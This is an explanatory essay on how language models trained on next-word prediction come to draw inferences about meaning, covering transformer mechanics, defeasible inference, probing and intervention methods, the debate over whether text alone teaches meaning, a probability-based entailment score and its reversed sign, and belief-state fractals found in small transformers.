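# How language models trained to predict the next word draw inferences about meaning

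## What a model must do to infer that the town was damaged

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the program on huge collections of text. Linguists, computer scientists and philosophers study to what extent this training leads a model to draw conclusions that a text supports but doesn't state, and what happens inside the model when it does.

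Suppose a user gives a current language model the text "Peter lives in a small town on the coast. Last night a hurricane hit the town" and asks whether the town is damaged. The model answers that it probably is, although the text never mentions damage and the model's basic training consisted only of predicting words. *Language and Thought* (2025) describes word prediction as "a very basic computational model of all forms of inference" in language, but adds that only some word prediction deserves to be called inference. Finishing the phrase "so long and thanks for" with "all" takes little more than memory, but the answer about Peter's town seems to take more. Philosophers and linguists still dispute whether text alone can teach meaning, and *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence on this question from the probabilities that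 models give to sentences.

### Next-word prediction

Strictly, models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are whole words, so the difference rarely matters for the examples below.

A program that can predict the next word can also assign a probability to an entire text, by the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

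The upright bar means "given". The probability of "a hurricane hit the town" is the probability that a text starts with "a", times the probability of "hurricane" after "a", times the probability of "hit" after "a hurricane", and so on to the end. This rule is exact, but it doesn't specify how to find the individual factors. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that we can't find them for whole sentences by counting what follows each occurrence of the words so far, because people keep writing new sentences and even the entire web is too small to supply the counts. The two sentences about Peter have quite possibly never occurred in that form. A model therefore has to estimate their continuation from texts that resemble them in some respects, and the estimate depends heavily on which respects those are.

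Training works on one token at a time. For each position in a text the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin, with a vocabulary of four words, the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Training then compares these with the word that actually comes next, using the cross-entropy loss:

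loss = −log P(actual next token | text so far)

If the next word is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 (with natural logarithms). If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. The formula for cross-entropy sums over the whole vocabulary, but the correct distribution assigns 1 to the actual next token and 0 to everything else, so only the term for the actual token remains. The training procedure averages the loss over many tokens and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower this average. It then repeats the process on more text, always using the true text as context rather than the model's own guesses.

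Suppose a training text reads "The hurricane passed over at midnight. By morning most of the roofs were gone." A model that gives "gone" a probability of 0.02 has a loss of 3.91 on that word, and one that gives it 0.20 has a loss of 1.61 (both probabilities are invented). The formula has no term for truth or damage, but anything in the weights that makes missing roofs more predictable after a hurricane lowers the loss, so training will tend to keep it. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point with the sentence "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers", from which a model can learn what kind of thing a dahlia is. The loss does not determine what form this knowledge takes. Either a large store of phrases about storms or something closer to an understanding of what wind does to buildings would lower it.

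Next-word prediction is harder to study by itself in the assistants that people talk to, because they have also been trained on instructions with suitable responses, on human preferences, and on problems with checkable answers. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts, can have its own effects on the model's behavior. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies, left out models fine-tuned for a specific task, partly because such models easily learn accidental patterns in the new data.

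### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all large language models share a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises that list through a stack of roughly a dozen to a hundred layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and the series of hidden states across the layers is called the residual stream. Each component takes the current state as input and adds its output to that state, so earlier information can remain alongside later additions.

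Two kinds of component do most of the work. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. As Jurafsky and Martin set it out, the head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The query of the current token i works like a search term and the keys of the tokens up to and including i like labels. The head scores each match, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions:

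score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

output(i) = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where the weights αᵢⱼ are the softmax of the scores over all j ≤ i

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. In "A hurricane hit Peter's town", a head working on "town" might put a weight of 0.6 on "hurricane" and 0.3 on "Peter" (invented numbers). The state of "town" would then receive a blend that comes mostly from those two words.

The other component is the MLP layer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the feedforward layer. It processes each token's hidden state separately, multiplying it by one matrix, applying a simple non-linear function (in the original design, setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Researchers think MLP layers store much of a model's knowledge.

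Any account of the hurricane inference has to fit the fact that only attention heads move information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the sentence above, the hidden state at "hurricane" cannot reflect Peter, because his name comes later. The model can therefore link the storm to the town only at "town" or later. If the sentence were "Peter's town met a hurricane", the model could make the link at "hurricane".

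After its last layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a final matrix to score the possible next tokens. Researchers sometimes apply this step early to see which word an intermediate layer would yield. A course page from Northeastern University shows this for "Miles Davis plays the", where successive layers give "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". The intermediate words look like steps toward an answer, but listing them does not explain how one led to the next.

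### Entailment and defeasible inference

"There are two cats on the sofa" entails "There is a cat on the sofa" because whenever the first sentence is true, the second must be true too. Anyone who understands the words can see this without knowing much about cats. Further information, such as that the cats are asleep or belong to a neighbour, cannot undo the entailment.

The step from hurricane to damage is a weaker, defeasible inference, which means that the conclusion is likely given the premise, but we may have to withdraw it if we learn more. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) use the example of a drinking glass that fell. We assume that it broke until we hear that it landed on a pile of laundry. They call a hypothesis defeasible, given a premise, if some update consistent with the premise would lead a human to find the hypothesis less likely. They call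 such an update a weakener, and one that makes the hypothesis more likely a strengthener.

For Peter's town, "the sea wall gave way" is a strengthener and "but it had weakened to a breeze" is a weakener. The second update arguably corrects the premise instead of adding to it, since a breeze is no longer a hurricane. "Every building there is a concrete bunker" weakens the inference without changing the premise. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) extends the idea to causes and effects, and requires any measure of causal strength to rise with supporting facts and fall with defeating ones. A fixed rule that hurricanes cause damage would not meet this requirement.

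To infer that the town was damaged, a model must know something about wind, water, the strength of ordinary roofs and how exceptions arise, as well as the meaning of "hurricane". The general link between hurricanes and damage appears in written text, so a model can learn it there. For example, an online database of everyday knowledge contains the entry *hurricane Causes devastation* with a frequency count of 29, which combines variants in which hurricanes "cause", "bring" or "leave" devastation. The exceptions are harder to learn, because nobody writes down all the circumstances in which a hurricane would do no harm.

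Datasets often blur the distinction. Rudinger and colleagues quote a widely used definition that says a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. By that standard, the hurricane example could count as entailment, and a high score on an "entailment" test may reflect knowledge of the world as much as knowledge of what a text logically implies.

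### The steps of the inference

To get Peter's town right, and to get it right for more than one wording, a model has to meet at least five demands:

1. Know what hurricanes usually do. This knowledge is general, and the texts that taught it need not mention Peter.
2. Attach the event to Peter's town and no other. If the text adds that Maria lives far inland, her town should not come out damaged.
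3. Update the state of the town. It was intact before the storm, and later sentences about its school or its harbour should fit the change.
4. Combine the new state with stored facts. If the text names the town as Galveston, a model may have learned elsewhere that Galveston lies on a low island, which makes flooding more likely.
5. Keep the conclusion open to correction, so that "but it had weakened to a breeze" lowers the probability of damage.

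These steps describe the task, and a model need not follow them in this order or keep them separate. A model that has learned enough associations could cover several steps at once.

There is evidence that a model can interpret a correction correctly and still fail at the last step. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on 900 generated conversations about things with invented names such as "Kitylu", so that the models could not answer from memorised facts. Each conversation set out some general rules and a hypothesis, then added one fact at a time. After each fact, the model had to answer whether the hypothesis held (yes, no or unknown) and, in conversations about rules with exceptions, whether the fact had strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or made no difference.

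Nearly all the models handled facts that supported their current answer better than facts that counted against it, and several correctly labelled a fact as weakening the hypothesis but still kept the hypothesis. In the example of Peter's town, such a model would label the breeze as making damage less likely and still answer that the town was damaged. Accuracy was also lower on harder items. In the conversations about rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered the yes-or-no question correctly 64.3% of the time on easy items and 55.1% on hard ones, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 50.8% to 31.4%. Neither is a current model, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between identifying a correction and acting on it.

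*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related weakness in most of the 28 models it covers. They either failed to distinguish defeasible inferences, which new information can overturn, from strictly valid ones, or treated general statements such as "birds fly" as having no exceptions.

### Answers, representations and computations

We can ask three questions about the hurricane case. Does the model draw the inference? Does it represent the information involved, such as that the storm struck Peter's town and spared Maria's? How does it compute the answer from the text? Chang and Bergen call research on the first question behavioural, meaning that it treats the model as a black box that takes in text and outputs probabilities. Answering the other two requires examining the model's hidden states.

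Different computations can produce the same correct answer, so a correct answer isn't enough to identify a model's representation or computation. Mueller (2026) shows this with a toy case in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*. A model labels "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative. A short list of keywords, in which "great" means positive and "hate" means negative, gives the same labels, though the two computations have little in common. Likewise, a rule that answers "damaged" whenever the word "hurricane" appears would pass the basic test about Peter's town but fail if the storm hit Maria's town instead.

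A model can score well on a real test set without reading the premise. Rudinger and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify updates as weakening or strengthening a hypothesis. Given the premise, hypothesis and update, it scored 81.6% on one part of their data, close to the human score of 83.6%. It still scored 79.7% without the premise and 65.1% with only the update. Always guessing the more common label would score 50.3%. So a classifier could label "it had weakened to a breeze" as weakening "the town is damaged" without reading that there was a hurricane. More careful tests, with swapped names or invented words, rule out particular shortcuts but not every alternative explanation for a model's answers, because different computations can give the same answers on any finite test.

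To find out what a model represents, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from hidden states. In an invented example, a researcher writes 1,000 stories about Peter and Maria. The hurricane hits Peter's town in half of them and Maria's in the other half, and all of them end with "This morning Peter's town is". The researcher records the hidden state of the final "town" at layer 10 and trains a probe on 800 stories to tell the two groups apart. On the remaining 200, the probe is right 95% of the time. Every story contains the same names and the same storm, so the presence of the word "hurricane" cannot explain the result, and the hidden state must carry information about which town was hit.

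The probe may be detecting the hit rather than the damage, since the two always occur together in these stories. Stories in which a concrete bunker is hit but not damaged would help to separate them. The model's later layers may also make no use of the information the probe found. Seminar slides from Imperial College London (2026) therefore class probes as evidence of association.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a story in which the hurricane hits Maria's town, and "damaged" gets a probability of 0.05 as the next word. The researcher then runs the same story again, but at layer 10 replaces the hidden state of the final "town" with the one from a story in which the hurricane hits Peter's town. If the probability of "damaged" rises to 0.60 (these numbers are also invented), something in the replaced state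 affects the output. Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, calls this kind of evidence causal and the evidence from probes representational.

This kind of swap changes everything in the hidden state at once. In the last layers, the state at the final token may hold little beyond the predicted word, in which case swapping it transfers the answer without showing how the model computed it. A narrower intervention changes the state only along the direction that the probe identified, which ties the effect more closely to the property in question. To explain the computation, researchers have to trace which attention heads and MLP layers put the information there and which ones use it afterwards. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour, though more than one circuit may account for the same behaviour.

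## Reading entailment from the probabilities of sentences

A model's output probabilities are the easiest place to look for signs of inference, because researchers can read them without examining hidden states. If a model has learned that flattened towns are damaged, this should affect the probability it gives to "The town was damaged" after "The hurricane flattened the town". Learning this might still not amount to understanding what the sentences mean.

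### Can text alone teach meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. What the speaker intends to communicate is usually about something outside language.

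Bender and Koller's best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a very intelligent octopus listens in. It learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and poses as one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. Then the other speaker, who is being chased by a bear and has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world. By the same reasoning, it could learn that messages about hurricanes precede messages about missing roofs without knowing what a roof is.

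One reply is that a program that predicts well which sentences occur together may need some grasp of contradiction and redundancy, because people tend to avoid both. After "I have two cats", someone might say "One is orange", but hardly anyone says "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. Merrill and colleagues trace this argument to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1954 that such patterns could be the data for a theory of meaning, and also find it in a 2020 essay by the linguist Christopher Potts. Potts has since become more confident, and in Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts* he sees "a lot of evidence" that models connect linguistic forms to concepts that humans would recognise.

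Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, points out that statistical models often recover unobserved variables. Suppose the octopus has worked out where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out. If it then comes ashore and someone shows it what the ends of each scale look like, it can pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender, so it must have learned part of the word's meaning underwater. Michael also responds to Bender and Koller's claim that a model trained on Java programs could not learn to run them. Programmers write tests that state what a function should return for a given input, and to predict the next token in such a test, a model in effect has to work out the function's value. Bender and Koller had anticipated this example, and they count the tests as partial contact with something beyond form.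 Michael accepts much of their position, in particular that a language model has no special access to which claims in its training text are true.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, rather than from the objects it refers to. This view is called conceptual role theory. For example, we can imagine postage stamps that are made of glass, bigger than a house, or only online, so our idea of a stamp can't come from the objects we have seen. These stamps all have the same role, since someone pays for each one and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Text contains clues to the relations between concepts because people used their concepts to write it, and Piantadosi and Hill suggest that entailments between sentences often match patterns in thought. They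 don't claim that models have the whole of human meaning, and they treat reference to objects as one part of a concept's role, a part that some concepts lack.

The philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism makes inference even more central to meaning. On this view, understanding "hurricane" means knowing what follows from calling a storm a hurricane, what would justify calling it one, and what calling it one would rule out. Brandom holds that these connections depend on norms, that is, on which inferences speakers hold each other to. Next-word prediction teaches a model which sentences people tend to write, and these can differ from what people ought to infer. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) apply inferentialism to language models and look for a source of norms in the later training on human preferences instead.

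Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "meaning". Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. Knowing that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle is an example of inferential semantics. Søgaard suspects that many people who say models have no semantics mean only that they lack referential semantics, and he argues that models have both kinds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes studying how the models work instead of seeking a yes-or-no answer. Entailment is a good place to start because both sides can agree on what would count as evidence that a model has learned it.

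### Speakers who avoid saying what is already clear

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) set out to prove that the probabilities of texts contain enough information to recover entailments. Their ideal language model gives every text exactly the probability with which speakers produce it. They represent the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true, so sentence x entails sentence y when y is true in every situation where x is true.

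The argument begins with an unrealistically simple speaker, who picks true sentences at random. Suppose there are three equally likely situations: a hurricane flattened the town, only tore off some roofs, or missed. In each situation, the speaker has four true sentences to choose from and picks twice, possibly choosing the same sentence both times (all these numbers are invented). Let x be "The town was flattened", which is true in one situation, and y be "The town was damaged", which is true in two.

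- The probability of x followed by y is 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/48.
- The probability of x followed by x is also 1/48.
- The probability of y followed by x is 1/48 again.
- The probability of y followed by y is 2/48, because y is true in two situations.

After saying x, the speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x, but after saying y, the speaker is only half as likely to say x as to repeat y. Merrill and colleagues prove that for all such speakers, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y.

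The example extends to the weaker inference from hurricane to damage. Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations in which a hurricane hits the town, the town is damaged in 95 of them, and each has the same number of true sentences (these numbers are also invented). "A hurricane hit the town. The town was damaged" is then 0.95 times as probable as "A hurricane hit the town" said twice. The theorem covers only a ratio of exactly 1, but with speakers this simple, a ratio just below 1 would indicate a defeasible inference.

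Of course, people don't choose true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen turn this into a formula for the probability that a speaker in situation w, having said x, goes on to say y. In its simplest form it is

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and c(y) is the cost of saying y, which might be its length. The term i(y | x, w) is the information that y adds for a listener who has already heard x:

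i(y | x, w) = log ℓ(w | xy) − log ℓ(w | x)

Here ℓ(w | x) is the probability that the listener gives to the actual situation after hearing x. If this probability is 0.2 after x and 0.4 after x and y, then y adds log 2, or about 0.69, units of information. If x entails y, the listener already knows y from x, so y adds 0. If two sentences take equal effort to say, one that adds 3 units is e³, or about 20, times as likely as one that adds none. Such speakers will rarely say "The town was damaged" after "The hurricane flattened the town".

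### From redundancy to a score

A low probability for y after x is not enough to establish entailment, because a long or complicated sentence is improbable even when it adds a lot. We need a way to remove the cost. The proof does this by comparing y with the option of saying nothing more. Write $ for the end of the text, which adds no information. In any one situation the formula gives

p(y | x, w) / p($ | x, w) = exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y) + c($))

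The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for both continuations, so it cancels. If x entails y, the information term is 0 in every situation in which a speaker would say x, and the ratio is exp(c($) − c(y)) in all of them. A collection of texts mixes speakers in many situations, but mixing cannot change a ratio that is the same everywhere. Hence, over the whole collection,

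p(xy) / p(x$) = exp(c($) − c(y))

We still don't know the costs. But every sentence entails itself, so the same equation must hold with y in place of x:

p(yy) / p(y$) = exp(c($) − c(y))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal whenever x entails y. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives the score:

score(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The difference log p(xy) − log p(x$) measures how likely y is after x, compared with stopping. The difference log p(yy) − log p(y$) measures the same for y after itself, where it adds nothing. A score of 0 means that y is as redundant after x as it is after y. The original proof concluded that entailment gives a score of 0 and that a score of 0 implies entailment. The second conclusion needs a qualification because, as Merrill and colleagues noted in 2024, a pair can also score 0 if y nearly contradicts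 x.

Let x be "The hurricane flattened the town" and y "The town was damaged", and suppose that an ideal model gives these log probabilities (invented, like those that follow):

- log p(xy) = −30
- log p(x$) = −18
- log p(yy) = −27
- log p(y$) = −15

The score is −30 + 18 + 27 − 15 = 0, as it should be for an entailment. The sentence "The hurricane approached the town" leaves open whether there was any damage. If it replaces x, and log p(xy) rises to −26 while the other numbers stay the same, the score is 4. The odds of speakers mentioning the damage rather than stopping are then e⁴, or about 55, times what they would be if the damage were already clear.

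The proof shows that the information is there in principle, but counting sentences is not a practical way to extract it. Merrill and colleagues estimate that getting reliable scores for four-word sentences this way would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, because each additional word multiplies the requirement by about 21. A language model's probability estimates might serve in place of counts.

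One experiment used a toy language of seven expressions and three possible situations, with texts from simulated speakers who followed the formula exactly. A simple model that predicted each expression from the previous two distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen were pessimistic about real language because the score requires the probability of a sentence said twice in a row. People rarely write such repetitions, so errors in this probability barely affect the training loss.

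### Testing real models

Two years later, Merrill and colleagues tried the score on models trained on ordinary text. They used the smallest and largest available versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and the chat version of Llama 2, which range from 117 million to 70 billion weights. The test data were pairs of sentences labelled by people, taken from the benchmarks RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI. MNLI alone supplied 392,702 pairs. The researchers merged the labels "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "not entailed" class. Such datasets often define entailment loosely, so some of the pairs are probably more like inferring damage from a hurricane than inferring one cat from two.

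The researchers computed the four log probabilities for each pair and combined them into a score, without asking the models whether one sentence followed from another or training them on the labels. They measured success with ROC-AUC, the percentage of the time that the score correctly ranks a randomly drawn entailed pair against a randomly drawn non-entailed pair. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

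The score separated the two classes well above chance on all four benchmarks, and better than a baseline that used only sentence length, but it was far from perfect. Models that were better at predicting ordinary web text also tended to separate the classes better. The researchers then tested copies of one model, Pythia-12b, saved at different points in its training. The separation improved as training went on, with a sharp rise on RTE, MNLI and WaNLI at around one billion tokens. Pythia-12b was trained only to predict the next word, so the improvement must have come from that training.

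This result gives some support to the view that models learn something about entailment from prediction. But the researchers had to invert the score to get these figures.

### The reversed sign

According to the theory, entailed pairs should score near 0 and other pairs higher. On all four benchmarks, the entailed pairs scored higher than the others. The models gave entailed sentences more probability than the theory allows, as if people were especially likely to say what they had already implied.

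This pattern remained when the researchers removed contradictory pairs from the "not entailed" class and compared entailed sentences only with neutral ones. Contradictions therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the class contained many of them and almost nobody contradicts themselves in the next sentence. The researchers also used logistic regression, a simple statistical procedure, to fit the weights of the four log probabilities to labelled examples. The fitted weights also favoured the reversed direction, but those for log p(yy) and log p(y$) were smaller, perhaps because transformers tend to copy earlier text and so overestimate how often people repeat a sentence.

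The reversal is not universal. The researchers also built five small test sets from templates, each for one kind of entailment:

| Construction | Premise | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that works better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | Original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | Mostly original |
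| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | Reversed |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | Reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | Reversed |

The connectives behave as Grice would predict, because someone who has just said "I saw James" has no reason to add "I saw James or Olivia". Two of the reversed cases are less surprising than they look. "None of the crops failed" contradicts its premise, so it should be improbable under either theory, and "Liam baked Noah" is so odd that a model would probably give it a low probability after almost any premise.

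The passives are more informative because they help rule out word overlap as a simpler explanation of the whole result. Entailed sentences in benchmarks often reuse words from the premise, so a model that simply favours sentences with familiar words could do well on the reversed test. Bender and Koller cite evidence that BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on such overlap in MNLI. But "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" each share one name and the idea of seeing with "Olivia saw Mia", and the models still tended to favour the first, which is the entailed one. Word overlap can't easily explain this preference, though it may contribute to the results on the large benchmarks.

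### How often people state the obvious

If the models' estimates are correct, people must be more redundant than Grice's principles suggest. To check, Merrill and colleagues took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant and shop reviews, and an online question-and-answer site. They used two automatic classifiers to find runs in which the first five sentences entailed the sixth, kept only those that both classifiers identified, and removed mistakes by hand. This procedure can miss entailed sentences but is unlikely to include many false ones, so the true rates are probably higher than those they found.

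The rates ranged from 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the two news collections. The theory predicts much lower rates. A typical sentence has at least 30 characters, and the information theorist Claude Shannon estimated that each character of English carries at least 0.4 units of information, so a new sentence should add at least 10 units. A speaker who follows the formula would then choose an entailed sentence at most once for every e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times they chose an informative one of the same length. That limit is less than 0.005%, and the observed rates are roughly 50 to 400 times as high.

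About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something the writer had already said, often for emphasis. A reviewer complaining about a lemon in a beer added that it was not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer described watery oysters at length and then wrote that they were disappointing. Storm reports often follow the same pattern, describing missing roofs and flooded streets before stating that the town suffered heavy damage. If such passages are common in the training data, a model can learn to predict the conclusion from the details, because people write it down even though readers could work it out.

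### Does explanation account for the reversal?

The existence of redundant sentences doesn't explain why entailed sentences should score higher than others, so Merrill and colleagues tried two extensions of the speaker model.

One possible explanation for the reversal is that speakers repeat themselves because listeners sometimes miss a sentence. If so, repeating the premise several times before the hypothesis should restore the test's original direction, since the listener would almost certainly have caught the premise. When researchers tried this, the reversed test worked even better. It also improved when they inserted blank spaces instead of repetitions, so the gain probably came from the extra tokens, which give a model more steps of computation. Noise in communication may explain why people repeat themselves, but it apparently doesn't explain the reversal.

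The other extension assumes that a good explanation makes its conclusion easier to say or understand. The cost of y then depends on what came before. Write Δ(x, y) for the amount by which x reduces the cost of y. The score becomes

score(x, y) = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

where E(x, y) is the score that the original theory would give. Suppose that Δ(y, y) is 6. An entailed sentence has E = 0, but the premise prepares the reader for it well, so Δ(x, y) = 5 and the score is −1. An unrelated sentence has E = 2 and Δ(x, y) = 1, so its score is −3 (all invented numbers). The original theory would put the entailed sentence lower, at 0 against 2, but the savings in cost reverse the order.

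If this account is right, irrelevant sentences in the premise should weaken the preparation and lower the score. Merrill and colleagues tested this by adding sentences such as "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". In all the models with about 70 billion weights, the score fell as they added more sentences, but smaller models gave inconsistent results. The researchers call this weak evidence, which seems right, since the added text might also lower the score simply by making it harder for a model to connect the two sentences about Olivia.

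They suggest that connectives are an exception because "I saw James or Olivia" introduces a person the premise hasn't mentioned, so the premise can't have prepared the reader for her. That explanation doesn't cover numbers, because "At least one of the crops failed" introduces nothing new. The theory also provides no way to measure Δ independently of the scores it is supposed to explain, so a large enough Δ can account for any reversal. The researchers acknowledge that the models might be making systematic errors, in which case the reversal would reveal more about transformers than about people. The corpus study makes such errors less likely to explain the whole pattern, but it doesn't rule them out.

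The evidence that explanation causes the reversal is therefore incomplete. There is better evidence that the models' probabilities carry information about entailment, because the result holds across several families of models and is stronger in models that predict better. Bender and Koller could accept this without giving up their position, since they grant that models learn "some reflection of meaning" from text. The octopus in their thought experiment could connect flattened towns with damaged ones and still be unable to recognise a town. An inferentialist would count the same connection as a small part of knowing what "flattened" means.

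The probabilities do not show how a model computes them. The researchers combined the four numbers into a score, but a model need not compute anything similar. It might work out the town's condition from the missing roofs, which would require something like a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible situations given the text so far. Or it might only have learned how reporters usually end a paragraph about a storm.

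## Small transformers that infer hidden states from word sequences

A reporter in a flattened town writes a different article from one in an intact town, even in the paragraphs that never mention damage. The town's state is a latent variable, a fact that shapes a text without appearing in it. A program that inferred the town's state from the early sentences could predict the later ones better than a program that only matched phrases.

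It is hard to check whether a model makes such inferences from real articles, because nobody can calculate the best possible guess about the town after each word. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on artificial languages, where they can calculate the best guess exactly.

### Updating a belief after one word

Suppose that 10% of articles about towns concern a town that a storm has struck. At a certain point in the article, the next word is "roofless" with probability 0.2 if a storm struck the town and 0.01 if not (these numbers and the others in this example are invented). A reader who sees the word can apply Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by the probability it gave to what the reader saw:

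P(struck | "roofless") = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.029 ≈ 0.69

The word "roofless" has raised the probability that the article is about a struck town from 0.1 to about 0.69, although the text still hasn't mentioned a storm. This changes the forecast of later words. If "shelter" has a probability of 0.05 in articles about struck towns and 0.002 in the others, then before "roofless" its overall probability was 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0068. Afterwards it is 0.69 × 0.05 + 0.31 × 0.002, or about 0.035, which is about five times as high.

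The same rule also applies to corrections. Suppose the next informative word is "festival", which has a probability of 0.001 if a storm struck and 0.01 if not. The belief that a storm struck then falls from 0.69 to 0.18.

A model can store the probabilities of "roofless" in the two kinds of article in its weights, because they are general knowledge. The belief about this particular town depends on the text, so the model has to compute it as it processes the text. How the model comes to treat "roofless" and "flattened" as similar evidence is a separate question.

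### Hidden Markov processes

The artificial languages come from hidden Markov processes. Such a process is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a next state, which may be the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. We can write these probabilities as one matrix per token, where the entry T⁽ˣ⁾ᵢⱼ is the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. If η is the observer's belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after token x is

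η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator just adds up the entries of the numerator. It equals the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand. In the storm example, a struck town stays struck, so the matrix for "roofless" has 0.2 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The belief (0.1, 0.9) becomes (0.020, 0.009), and dividing by 0.029 gives (0.69, 0.31). For things that change during a text, such as the place of an object that someone moves between boxes, the other entries would not be zero.

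A process that repeatedly writes 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1) shows why a good predictor should track more than the next token. In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai work through an observer's updates by hand. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the random digit is 1 only half the time. If the second digit is also 1, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random digit, since a random digit is always followed by 0. From then on, the observer knows the position exactly.

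An observer who has read nothing and one who has read "01" should both give 0 and 1 equal probability as the next digit. But the second observer knows that the next digit is the random one and that a 0 must follow it, while the first can't predict the digit after next. A predictor that kept only its forecast of the next digit couldn't distinguish these two cases.

### A fractal in the residual stream

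In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used this theory to predict what they would find inside a trained network. Their main example was a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. It stays in its current state 90% of the time, and each state has its own token, which it emits 85% of the time.

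A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state. Reading a letter moves every point according to the update rule, which squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy inside the original. Each of the three letters squeezes the triangle in its own way. Repeating these updates produces copies within copies, and the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

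The researchers trained a transformer with four layers to predict the next letter. They then recorded its residual stream, which has 64 numbers per token, for all possible inputs, and calculated the correct belief for each. Ordinary linear regression gave them the map that best turned the 64 numbers into the three probabilities:

b ≈ W a + c

Here a is the hidden state, b is the correct belief, and W and c are the fitted numbers. A plot of the fitted beliefs showed the fractal, even though the network had only ever received letters.

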